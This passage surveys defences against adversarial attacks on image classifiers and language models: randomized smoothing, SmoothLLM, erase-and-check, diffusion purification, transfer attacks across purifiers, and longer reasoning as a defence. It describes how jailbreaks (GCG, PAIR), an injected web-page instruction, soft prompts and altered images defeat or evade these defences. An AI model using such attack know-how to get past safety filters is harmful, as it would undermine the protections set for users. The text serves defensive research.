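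Using a different kind of noise doesn't solve the problem. Three groups independently proved versions of this limit in 2020. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, shows that if the noise is drawn independently for each number from the same distribution, the largest change to every number that it can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is how many numbers the picture contains. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, by Blum, Dick and colleagues, proves that certifying a change of fixed size requires the variance of the noise to grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixels. Dividing the Euclidean radius by √d, as in the calculation above, is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do.

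*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest result. The limit holds for any noise, even noise chosen separately for each picture, as long as the certificate relies only on how often each label comes up.

The limits apply only to guarantees that must hold for every classifier with the same label probabilities, so a particular classifier may resist much larger changes than anyone can certify this way. The limits are also less severe when a picture has many pixels but little extra detail. Cohen and colleagues observed that larger pictures remain recognisable under stronger noise. If a picture of 56 by 56 pixels is enlarged to 224 by 224, averaging each block of 16 pixels recovers the original and reduces the noise to a quarter, so the large version can tolerate four times as much noise. The Euclidean radius is then four times as large,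 but so is √d, and the guarantee per pixel is unchanged.

### SmoothLLM and fragile jailbreaks

Text is made of discrete tokens, so it has no equivalent of the faint noise added to images. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses random character changes instead. It builds on the finding that jailbreak strings produced by GCG, a widely used search program, usually stop working when a small percentage of their characters are changed.

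SmoothLLM makes several copies of a request and randomly changes some characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a second program classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM then returns an answer from whichever group is larger. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on the Vicuna model and about half the time on Llama 2. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models.

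Robey and colleagues also give a certificate, which assumes that the jailbreak string is k-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. Under this assumption, they can calculate how likely the defence is to stop the attack. In their Llama 2 experiments, the average request had 168 characters, of which the last 95 were the jailbreak string. If SmoothLLM replaces 10% of the request's characters in each copy, or 16, and k is 8, about 78% of the copies will have enough changes in the jailbreak string to disable it. The chance that at least half of ten copies are safe is then about 99%.

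This guarantee differs from Cohen's in scope as well as in the kind of noise. Cohen's theorem covers every possible change up to a given length, while this one covers a single attack whose fragility the defender already knows. If an attacker finds a sturdier string, the theorem still holds but does not apply to that string. Assuming a known fragility also lets the method use few samples. Under Cohen's rules, ten unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 0.003σ at 99.9% confidence, which is practically nothing.

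The assumption isn't quite true even of the attacks that inspired it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed more and more characters in jailbreak strings and found that success faded gradually, with no sudden drop to zero. For random replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The attack's success rate falls below 5% at six changes but never below 1.3%. The paper therefore replaces "always fails" with "fails at least 95% of the time" and recalculates the defence's probability of success. In its example, ten copies are enough to bring that probability to 95%.

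They describe the original assumption as too conservative, but it is too optimistic for attacks that survive k or more changes. Their own version reflects known attacks more accurately. However, it is closer to a forecast than to a proof, because the curve comes from two existing attack methods on models with seven billion parameters, and they assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

Robey's group tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. GCG needs to calculate how each token affects the output, and SmoothLLM's random changes to characters block that calculation. So the group attacked a substitute that adds noise to tokens instead, then tried the resulting strings on SmoothLLM. These strings worked no better than ordinary attack strings. This is only moderately reassuring, because other attacks may not need that calculation.

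SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model calls by the number of copies, usually 20 or fewer. This is far fewer than the roughly 256,000 calls GCG makes to find one string, but the defender must make the extra calls on every request, while the attacker has to find the string only once. SmoothLLM also makes answers worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The group's partial remedy is to use the noisy copies only for the vote and, if the request is voted safe, answer the original text. This restored the undefended score on a test of following instructions.

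### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), contains a simpler proof that needs no assumption about how fragile an attack is. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a program that labels a request harmful or harmless. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defender runs the filter on the full text, then on the text with the last token erased, the last two erased, and so on up to 20, and rejects the request if the filter flags any version.

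One of the shortened versions must be the original harmful request with nothing added. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check will flag the attacked version too, whatever the added tokens are. The defender can therefore find the certified detection rate without running any attacks, by testing the filter on plain harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, reached 100% on 120 requests.

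These rates depend on the filter and the test set. The 120 requests came from the same collection as the filter's training examples, so 100% may be too high for requests written differently. But erasing tokens clearly helps. Without it, GCG could make the DistilBERT filter miss every harmful request by adding 20 tokens. In a version that saves computation by checking only a random 30% of the shortened texts, the filter caught more than 90% of the attacked requests, though without a guarantee.

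The number of texts the filter would have to check depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. The table shows this number for an input of 50 tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | About 18.3 million |

In the group's tests with scattered tokens, on harmless requests averaging only about 14 tokens, checking took 0.32 seconds when the limit was two tokens and 28 seconds when it was six. Each additional text checked also raises the chance of a false alarm, because one flag is enough to reject the request. Erase-and-check still accepted 97% of harmless requests with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

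Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same shortened texts. A vote could certify at most half as many added tokens, since more than half of the versions would have to look harmful. Their rule needs no majority because it only protects against harmful requests passing as harmless. Attackers have little reason to want the opposite error, so the defender can treat a single warning as decisive. An image classifier with a thousand classes has no comparable safe answer to default to.

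### Hiding or deleting most of the input

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, stay closer to Cohen's original plan. They hide most of the user's tokens at random, but none of the developer's instructions, and have the model decide from the rest whether to refuse. They repeat this many times. Because a model used to complete sentences does badly on such fragments, they also train it on partly hidden requests. On Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of GCG-style attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on ordinary requests, compared with 74.3% under a defence that changes characters.

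Those figures come from attacks the group ran. Their certificate is a separate matter, and the rule they print for it is wrong. Let P₀ be the probability that a random selection of visible tokens includes none of the tokens the attacker changed. Cheng's group certifies an answer if

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P₀.

Suppose the model sees half the tokens each time and refuses 60% of the time, and the attacker changes one token. P₀ is then 0.5, and the rule certifies the refusal, since 0.6 − 0.4 is greater than 0. But the changed token is visible half the time and could prevent every refusal in those cases, which might leave only 10%. The correct condition is

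p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P₀).

If the model sees 20 of 100 tokens at a time, even unanimous refusals guarantee protection against at most three changed tokens. To cover 20 changed tokens, a typical length for a GCG string, the model could see only three. With so little text, few models could tell a harmful request from a harmless one, however well trained they were.

Malware detection can use much the same method with random deletion. Kumar and colleagues mention that Huang and other researchers did this in 2023 to defend against attackers who alter a small part of a program. Deleting bytes would stop the program from running, but the detector only reads the noisy copies. If the defender deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%, all of 138 altered bytes disappear from a copy with a probability of 0.995¹³⁸, or just over 50%. A detector that gave the same answer on every copy of the original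 would then still give that answer on most copies of the altered program. But it would have to recognise a harmful program of one million bytes from about 5,000 of them, and the guarantee would still be far too small to cover an attacker who pastes in a large piece of a harmless app.

Researchers have also applied smoothing to graphs and three-dimensional point clouds. *AdaptDel* (2025), a paper on smoothing by deletion, cites work on certificates for both.

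### Attacks on a picture and its caption together

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that if a model reads pictures and text, certificates from smoothing each separately can't, in general, be combined to cover changes to both. Suppose a safety filter flags 90% of the noisy copies of an input, and the worst permitted change to either the text or the picture alone lowers that to 60%. That is still a majority, but both changes together might leave only 30%.

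Their solution uses the idea behind Cohen's proof, which comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics. For each noisy copy, they calculate how much more likely it would be to arise from the attacked input than from the original. Because the noise in the picture and the noise in the text are independent, this ratio is the ratio for the picture times the ratio for the text. The worst possible classifier makes its mistakes on the copies with the highest combined ratio. From that, they can work out how far a picture may change when the attacker may also edit a given number of tokens.

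They also let the filter reject an input when far fewer than half of the copies look unsafe. If τ is the share of flagged copies needed for rejection, the radius for the picture alone becomes σ × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)]. With noise of 0.5 and 90% of copies flagged, lowering τ from 50% to 10% doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28. Like erase-and-check, this uses one-sidedness and makes false alarms more likely.

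MMCert (Wang et al., 2024) also covers several inputs at once. It keeps a random sample of the basic elements of each input, classifies many such samples, and takes a vote. The certificate covers an attacker who adds, deletes or changes a limited number of elements in each input. This treats all inputs alike, which is attractive for a shared defence. However, the limit applies to the number of altered elements, regardless of how much each one changed, so an attack that shifts every pixel slightly exceeds it.

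Delattre's group tested an MMCert-style method on memes whose picture and caption each look harmless but are hateful together. The method certified none of them, whatever share of the elements it kept, apparently because random sampling destroys the combination that makes these memes hateful. The group chose a test that suits its own method, so the result doesn't show how MMCert performs on other tasks.

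Computation is a further obstacle for large models. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), a certificate takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical when a large model must write an answer for each one. A defender who accepts a smaller radius can avoid nearly all of this computation. If all samples give the same result, 100,000 of them certify a radius of about 3.8σ, 1,000 certify 2.5σ, and 100 certify 1.5σ.

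### What carried over from images

Two parts of randomised smoothing moved easily from images to text, but almost everything else had to change. The first is the vote among altered copies of the input. The second is the style of proof, in which the defender works out the worst behaviour consistent with the votes, although SmoothLLM and erase-and-check do not use this kind of proof.

| Method | How it alters the copies | What limits the attacker | What the proof guarantees |
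|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Noise on every pixel value | Length of the change | The winning label stays the same |
| SmoothLLM | Random new characters | The attack must fail after k changes | A probability of stopping that attack |
| Erase-and-check | Every permitted erasure | Number of added tokens | A request the filter flags will still be flagged |
| Cheng and colleagues, with the corrected rule | Hidden tokens | Number of changed tokens | The decision to refuse stays the same |
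| Delattre and colleagues | Noise on the picture, random edits to the text | Length of one change and number of edits | The "unsafe" label stays in place |

Randomised smoothing is therefore one method that engineers adapt to each domain. Its success across domains is little evidence of a common cause, because Cohen's theorem would also hold for two classifiers whose weaknesses had nothing in common.

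### Why small edits are the wrong measure for a paraphrase

A certificate against small edits is less useful for text than for pictures, because the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A person can rewrite a refused request as a scene in a novel or a plea from a worried parent and keep hardly any of the original words. None of these certificates covers such a rewrite, which changes perhaps a hundred tokens.

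The proof for erase-and-check also requires the text to contain the original request, with only additions around it. Erasing words cannot turn a paraphrase back into the request that the filter could recognise, so detection depends on whether the filter recognises the new wording.

SmoothLLM has the opposite difficulty, because the few typing errors that break a GCG string leave a persuasive paraphrase readable. Robey and colleagues tested it against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

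*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes altering the copies in ways that preserve their meaning, partly because random characters damage ordinary answers too much. This seems better suited to paraphrases, but it makes a proof harder. The defender would need to know how likely two different requests are to produce the same rewording, which is hard to calculate for a language model that rewrites freely.

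Even a perfect certificate for paraphrases would guarantee only that the model gives the same answer to all of them. If a story gets a model to help with something dangerous on 99% of its noisy copies, smoothing would certify the harmful answer because the majority is so large.

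## Input cleaning, and why similar defences can fail together

Purification, like randomised smoothing, changes an input before it reaches the model. Smoothing takes a vote over the model's outputs on randomly altered copies, while a purifier tries to remove the attacker's changes and pass on something close to the original. Purification rarely comes with a proof of robustness, but it appeals as a shared defence because it leaves the model unchanged. One purifier could be used with many models, including ones their owners can't retrain.

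### Filters, compression and diffusion

The simplest purifiers are filters. A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels around it, which removes fine noise along with fine detail.

JPEG, the common picture format, compresses a picture by describing each small block as a mixture of standard patterns and rounding the amount of each pattern. Suppose it rounds to the nearest ten. If an attacker raises an amount from 47 to 49, the change has no effect because both round to 50. But raising an amount from 44 to 46 changes the rounded result from 40 to 50, which makes the attacker's change five times as large. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can look for amounts close to a rounding boundary, such as 45.

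Diffusion models learn to produce realistic pictures by removing noise a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned one into a purifier called DiffPure. It first mixes the picture x with random noise z,

noisy picture = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z,

and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture survives. The group proved that adding noise makes attacked pictures, as a population, harder to tell from clean ones. But too much noise also destroys whatever shows that the picture is of a cat, so the defender has to settle on an amount in between.

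When α = 0.8 and pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1, a change of 4/255 of the range shrinks to about 0.028, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.45, 16 times as large. The noise hides the change to each number, but most of the noise cancels out across a picture of 150,528 numbers, as random changes do in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Along the attacker's chosen direction, the attack is still about 24 times as strong as the noise. The defence therefore relies heavily on reconstruction by the diffusion model, which is another neural network that an attacker can target.

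In early tests under a standard attack, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained classifiers of the time by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet, without retraining the classifier.

### Attacks on the purifier itself

Later attacks removed most of that robustness. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack that backpropagates through the denoising steps and was much more effective than earlier attacks that accounted for the purifier. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then found two general faults in how researchers had tested these defences.

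One fault was inaccurate calculation. Working out each pixel's exact effect through many denoising steps takes so much memory that researchers had used approximations or faulty code. The other fault was that testers usually cleaned the finished attack only once, although the result is random. If an altered picture still works after 10% of random cleanings, the attack will usually fail in a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the picture ten times will succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

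With both faults corrected, accuracy under attack fell below 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues also argue that an accurate attack steers the diffusion model itself into reconstructing a picture that fits the wrong label. Classifying several cleaned copies and taking a vote helped somewhat, but smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels reduced accuracy to near zero even with the vote. These attacks were limited by a measure of perceived similarity to the original, with no fixed limit per pixel, so the result isn't directly comparable with tests at 4/255.

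### Cleaning for agents, speech and text

Researchers have nevertheless applied purifiers to other systems. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested them on the input to an agent that picks a requested product from five photos on a shop page. The attacker alters the photo of a different product so that the agent picks that one instead. The attack budget was 64/255, so the changes were visible, but people could still recognise the products.

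When the attacker didn't know about the defence, the agent picked correctly 87.5% of the time with a diffusion purifier called DC and 40.0% with JPEG compression. Both defences lowered accuracy on clean pages by about three points. An adaptive attacker, who optimised through the defence, reduced the figures to 57.5% and 8.3%. A version of DC with more noise fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points. Better attacks could lower all of these adaptive results.

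The same purifier also needed adjusting for different pictures. Diffusion models often work on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and shrinking photographs to that size lowered scores on questions about the text in them by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues instead cleaned the photographs at full size in overlapping tiles, which cut the loss to between 4.0 and 10.8 points, depending on how they combined the cleaned copies.

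Akbarian and colleagues built a purifier to protect the shared encoder ImageBind from pictures altered to match a text chosen by the attacker. It passes a picture ten times through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the picture into a short code with some randomness and rebuilds it, and then takes the most common answer. The share of generated pictures matching the attacker's text fell from 62% to 0%, and the share matching the true label rose from 0% to 43%, about the same as with no attack. But the attack was fragile, since JPEG compression or flipping the picture left to right also stopped it completely. These changes recovered the true label less often, 25% and 17% of the time respectively.

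The group also let an attacker optimise through the autoencoder, and no attempt succeeded within 3,000 steps. They attribute this partly to the autoencoder disrupting the calculation the attack depends on. Defences that work this way have often failed once somebody designed a better attack.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies the method to audio to protect programs that detect computer-generated speech. The paper includes an adaptive attack, but that attack approximates the purifier's effect. Kassis and colleagues' results suggest that such a test may make the defence look stronger than it is.

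The evidence for text is thinner. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reviews four cleaners that use diffusion or a similar method. The oldest hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps, which may replace an odd word that an attacker planted with a more common one. It may also change the meaning. For example, if it hides "not" in "the film was not good", the language model could well fill the gap with "very". MaskPure repeats this procedure with different random gaps. DiffuseDef is closer to DiffPure, because it adds noise to the text's representation and removes it in several steps. CoDefend protects models that take both pictures and text as input, by cleaning the picture and adding a protective prefix to the prompt.

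Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published adaptive attack on any of the four, but their search ended in May 2026 and wasn't fully systematic, so they may have missed one. DiffPure also looked strong before anyone attacked it properly, so the reported gains for these four are best read as upper limits. The three text cleaners protect classifiers that judge things like sentiment or topic. A jailbreak written in fluent prose contains no odd words to replace, so there is little reason to expect these cleaners to stop it.

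### One attack against eight purifiers

An attacker who optimises through a purifier normally has to know which purifier it is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) showed that knowing a similar one can be enough. In its "transfer-only" threat model, the attacker has full access to one defended system but no access to the target, and can't even send the target trial inputs.

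The group made its tests stricter than usual. Researchers often test transfer with a budget of 16/255 and count any wrong answer as a success, but a change that large can spoil a picture enough to confuse models that share no weaknesses. The main tests therefore used 4/255. The best of seven attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier fooled other ordinary classifiers 71.9% of the time at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255.

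Some tests at 16/255 counted an attack as successful only if it produced a chosen wrong label, which general damage to a picture rarely does. Others compared ordinary and robust models of the same design, to check whether a shared design explains transfer. Wang and colleagues set out to use only pictures that every system classified correctly before the attack, so that existing mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks.

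They built each attack through DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, placed in front of a ResNet-50 classifier. The attack was ordinary projected gradient descent, except that each step averaged over five random cleanings. They then gave the same altered pictures to eight other purifiers. The table shows how often the classifier behind each purifier was wrong at 4/255. The last column shows the results for attacks built through a mean filter instead.

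| Purifier | Attack built with no purifier | Attack built through DDIM | Attack built through a mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| DC | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
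| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Wang's group reports an average success rate of 80.4% for the attack built through DDIM, but that average includes the classifier with no purifier, which the attack fooled 87.6% of the time. Across the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for attacks that ignored purification.

At a larger budget of 8/255, the purifiers mostly failed on the same pictures, an overlap that averages alone don't show. The attack's failures across all eight purifiers add up to only 10.6% of the pictures, so at least 89.4% of the altered pictures got past every one. At 16/255, the attacker could also force a chosen wrong label about 81% of the time, which is hard to explain as general damage to the pictures.

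The 79.5% is probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Every system in this test had the same ResNet-50 classifier behind its purifier, so the attacker effectively knew most of the target. Wang and colleagues used the same classifier to isolate the purifiers. They point out that this didn't guarantee transfer, since attacks built through a mean filter mostly failed against diffusion. But a company that keeps its purifier private would probably keep its classifier private too, and the experiment doesn't measure how much protection that adds.

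Existing mistakes may also account for a few points. The reported accuracy on clean pictures ranges from 87.0% to 97.8% across the eight purifiers. It would be 100% if every system had classified every picture correctly beforehand. If those figures come from the same pictures as the attacks, these mistakes could account for up to about seven points of the average, which would leave most of the effect intact.

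To explain the transfer, the group mapped where each purifier's output still responds to small random changes in the input. Every pair of maps overlapped. This fits the idea of a shared weakness, but it is weak evidence because the maps show where a purifier is sensitive, not which changes would fool the classifier. Two poor purifiers that still respond to changes across most of a picture would have similar maps even if different attacks worked on them.

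### Robust classifiers and vision encoders

Wang's group ran similar tests on four adversarially trained classifiers and on three robust vision encoders, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. Each encoder processed pictures for the same language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered questions about them. The table gives averages for the simple attack at 4/255.

| Systems | Success on the system attacked | Success on the others |
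|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers, attack built on ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 2.8% |
| Adversarially trained classifiers | 30.2% | 5.8% |
| Robust vision encoders | 13.5% | 8.2% |

Adversarial training made each system much harder to attack, but the attacks that did work were more likely to work on other systems too. Between robust classifiers, the transfer rate was about a fifth of the direct success rate, and between robust encoders it was about three-fifths. Attacks built on FARE worked almost as often on SimCLIP (11.6%) as attacks built on SimCLIP itself (12.8%). All three encoders are retrained versions of CLIP, so some of this may come from their common origin. But a common origin isn't enough by itself, because attacks built on the original CLIP worked on its robust versions at most 0.6% of the time.

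Sharing a design wasn't enough for attacks to transfer reliably either. Attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, and attacks built on the robust model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

In absolute terms, these two families still stopped more than 90% of transferred attacks at 4/255. Wang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks could reveal weaknesses in them, as they did with the purifiers. That is possible. The transfer rate between robust classifiers was already 37.2% at 16/255, although under their own rules results at that budget count as weaker evidence.

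All of these tests altered only images and left any text unchanged. The group tested transfer only within each family, so the study doesn't show whether an attack built through a purifier would defeat an adversarially trained classifier. The group also left out defences that detect and reject attacks.

### Standardisation and diversity

A universal framework would recommend its best defence to everyone. Suppose 100 organisations each use a defence with a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about five organisations will have a problem that year. If all 100 use the same defence and any failure affects all of them, there is a 95% chance that none will have a problem and a 5% chance that all will. The expected number of failures is five in both cases. A shared defence also gives attackers more reason to spend months trying to break it, although it gives testers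 more reason to examine it.

Keeping the exact defence secret doesn't remove this risk if an attack built against a similar public defence also works against the secret one. Choosing a defence at random for each input may not help much either. With the eight purifiers in the table, the attack built through DDIM would still succeed 79.5% of the time.

Wang's group proposes making diversity among defences a goal in its own right. Developers would train defences to be sensitive in different places or to rely on different features of a picture, then test whether an attack on one defence works on the others. The group didn't build or test any such defences.

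Their results support the idea only indirectly. Transfer was weak where the sensitivity maps differed, as between ordinary and robust classifiers, but those pairs also differed in strength, and a defender gains little by adding a weak defence to a strong one. For example, attacks built through the mean filter rarely got past DiffPure, but attacks built through DDIM got past the mean filter 94.2% of the time. Combining the two kinds of defence therefore adds little useful diversity, because an attacker facing both would build the attack through the stronger one.

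Combining defences would be useful only if they were about equally strong and had different weaknesses. The same condition applies when engineers combine detectors from different teams, as in TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors. An obvious candidate is a purifier placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier, a combination of defence families that Wang and colleagues did not test.

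## Longer reasoning as a defence for text and images

Adversarial training and purification both require a guess about what attacks will look like, either to generate them or to remove them. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a defence that needs no such guess. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its operator can let it write more of them. The OpenAI group gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, different amounts of inference-time compute (computing done while answering rather than during training). The group didn't train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

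Longer reasoning is attractive as a shared defence because an operator can turn up the same setting for any task. It also tends to improve answers to ordinary inputs, whereas adversarial training often makes them worse.

### Tasks with clear rules

In the simplest task, the model had to solve a problem such as 66 × 53. The prompt told it to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker could write anything there. One attack filled the space with worked examples that all gave the answer 42. Others tried to make the model add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. The attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the reasoning got longer, however many examples the attacker used. For the multiply-by-7 attack, the rate rose before it fell, probably because a model that barely reasons can't carry out the attacker's instruction either.

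In a more realistic test, Zaremba's group gave the models a factual question and a web page that contained the answer. An attacker had added text to the page telling the models to reply "COMPROMISED". Here too, longer reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

The group also used soft prompts, which are learned vectors that an attacker with full access to the model can insert in place of words. Longer reasoning helped against these in nearly every task, but an attacker who could insert enough vectors of unlimited size still succeeded almost every time. In one example, the attack made the model answer 42 even though it had correctly worked out that the answer was 259 and noted that it should ignore the marked text.

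### Unclear rules and altered pictures

When attackers wanted help with something harmful, the models became steadily more robust against 35 known jailbreaks as they reasoned for longer. But another language model, given up to 25 attempts to rewrite each harmful request and learn from its failures, succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker usually removed the sign of bad intent, for example by turning a request for help into a general question, so the answer might not break any rule. In a related test, a model explained how people had plagiarised academic work in the past. The automatic grader counted this as a failure, although the answer did little more than describe copying without citation. Some of the attacks counted as successful may therefore be grading errors. Others exploit real gaps in the rules,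 and longer reasoning can't prevent an answer that the rules permit.

Human attackers needed more attempts to succeed against o1-preview when it reasoned for longer. Forty attackers, who didn't know which of five reasoning levels they faced, averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels were about equal, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts.

The picture test used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. A version of o1 that accepts pictures had to name what each photograph showed. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the longest reasoning tested, a difference of about 14 pictures. Even that may overstate the gain in robustness, because Zaremba's group counted every wrong label as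 a successful attack and longer reasoning also improved accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

### Whether the model can still read the picture

McDonald and colleagues think the problem arises before reasoning begins, because a model reasons from its image encoder's output, which an attack can corrupt. Their example is an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model without adversarial training, described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Given only that description, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the label "seashore", however long it reasoned. A much more robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. Given that description, Claude chose the wrong bird after a little reasoning and the coot after a lot.

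The proposed explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that extra computation at inference helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. A model trained on altered images should therefore gain more from reasoning about new altered images.

To test this, the group compared three related models. LLaVA-1.5 uses an ordinary CLIP encoder. FARE-LLaVA uses one briefly retrained to resist attacks with a budget of 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA is the system built on ΔCLIP, with adversarial training at 8/255 throughout. Their average scores on four tests with attacked images were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively. These averages combine caption scores with accuracy on questions, so they are better for ranking the models than for measuring their robustness.

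McDonald's group first asked whether a clear instruction is enough. They use the term "security specification" for a rule about how the model should treat an attacker's input, such as the order to ignore marked text. They took a picture with an insult printed on it and altered it by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the insult. In some runs, they instructed the model not to let text in the picture influence its answer. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to write the insult.

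After 300 attack steps, the loss on Delta2-LLaVA was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. On FARE-LLaVA, the instruction raised the loss only from 7.0 to 7.2. On LLaVA-1.5, the loss was 2.0 without the instruction, and the attack succeeded outright with it.

The benefit for Delta2-LLaVA depended on an unusual set-up. The researchers had written a correct description of the scene at the start of the model's answer, so the model could follow the instruction by stopping there. When they replaced the description with random words, the instruction raised the loss only from 11.3 to 12.3. When they wrote nothing in advance, the instruction had little effect on any of the models. The result fits the hypothesis, but real systems don't usually start with a correct answer.

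In another experiment, the group repeated a sentence in the prompt up to five times as a crude substitute for reasoning. With changes of up to 64/255, an attacker needed an average of 25 steps to fool Delta2-LLaVA without the sentence and 63 with five copies. For LLaVA-1.5, the number rose only from 6 to 7. FARE-LLaVA gained little with changes this large, but at 16/255, closer to the size used in its training, the number rose from 19 to 27. However, the sentence gave away the correct answer, for example that a round ball lay in the grass, and the group told the model to trust the sentence over the picture. The experiment therefore measures how well a model uses a trusted hint, which isn't quite the same as reasoning.

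The Attack-Bard results are closer to ordinary use. Each model chose a label either directly or after describing and thinking about the picture.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Altered, direct | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
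| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The last two models are much larger than the others and had to choose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Their size didn't make up for the lack of hardening.

McDonald's group reports that reasoning significantly improved accuracy on altered pictures only for the two hardened models. This finding depends on a strict threshold of p < 0.01. LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.5 points with a p-value of 0.042, and the difference between its gain and FARE-LLaVA's was only six pictures. The comparison with clean pictures is more telling. Reasoning helped the hardened models about as much on altered pictures as on clean ones, while the other models lost roughly half the benefit or more.

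Finally, the group hardened a model built to reason at length, InternVL 3.5 with the gpt-oss 20B language model. It retrained only the image encoder, with the FARE method, on one machine with four graphics processors. Reasoning for thousands of tokens then made the model significantly more accurate on Attack-Bard, which it hadn't done with the original encoder. When given an altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded it was absent, and answered incorrectly.

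This is good evidence that the encoder was the bottleneck, but it doesn't establish that more robust models always gain more. Encoders trained against smaller attacks were more accurate on altered pictures to begin with, yet they gained little from longer reasoning. The group suggests that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. The Attack-Bard pictures weren't designed to fool the hardened model, so an adaptive attack could well do more damage.

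### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so made it easier to attack, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. They also found that, at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. The model may have become stuck in unproductive loops, although a confusing input could also cause both the long reasoning and the error.

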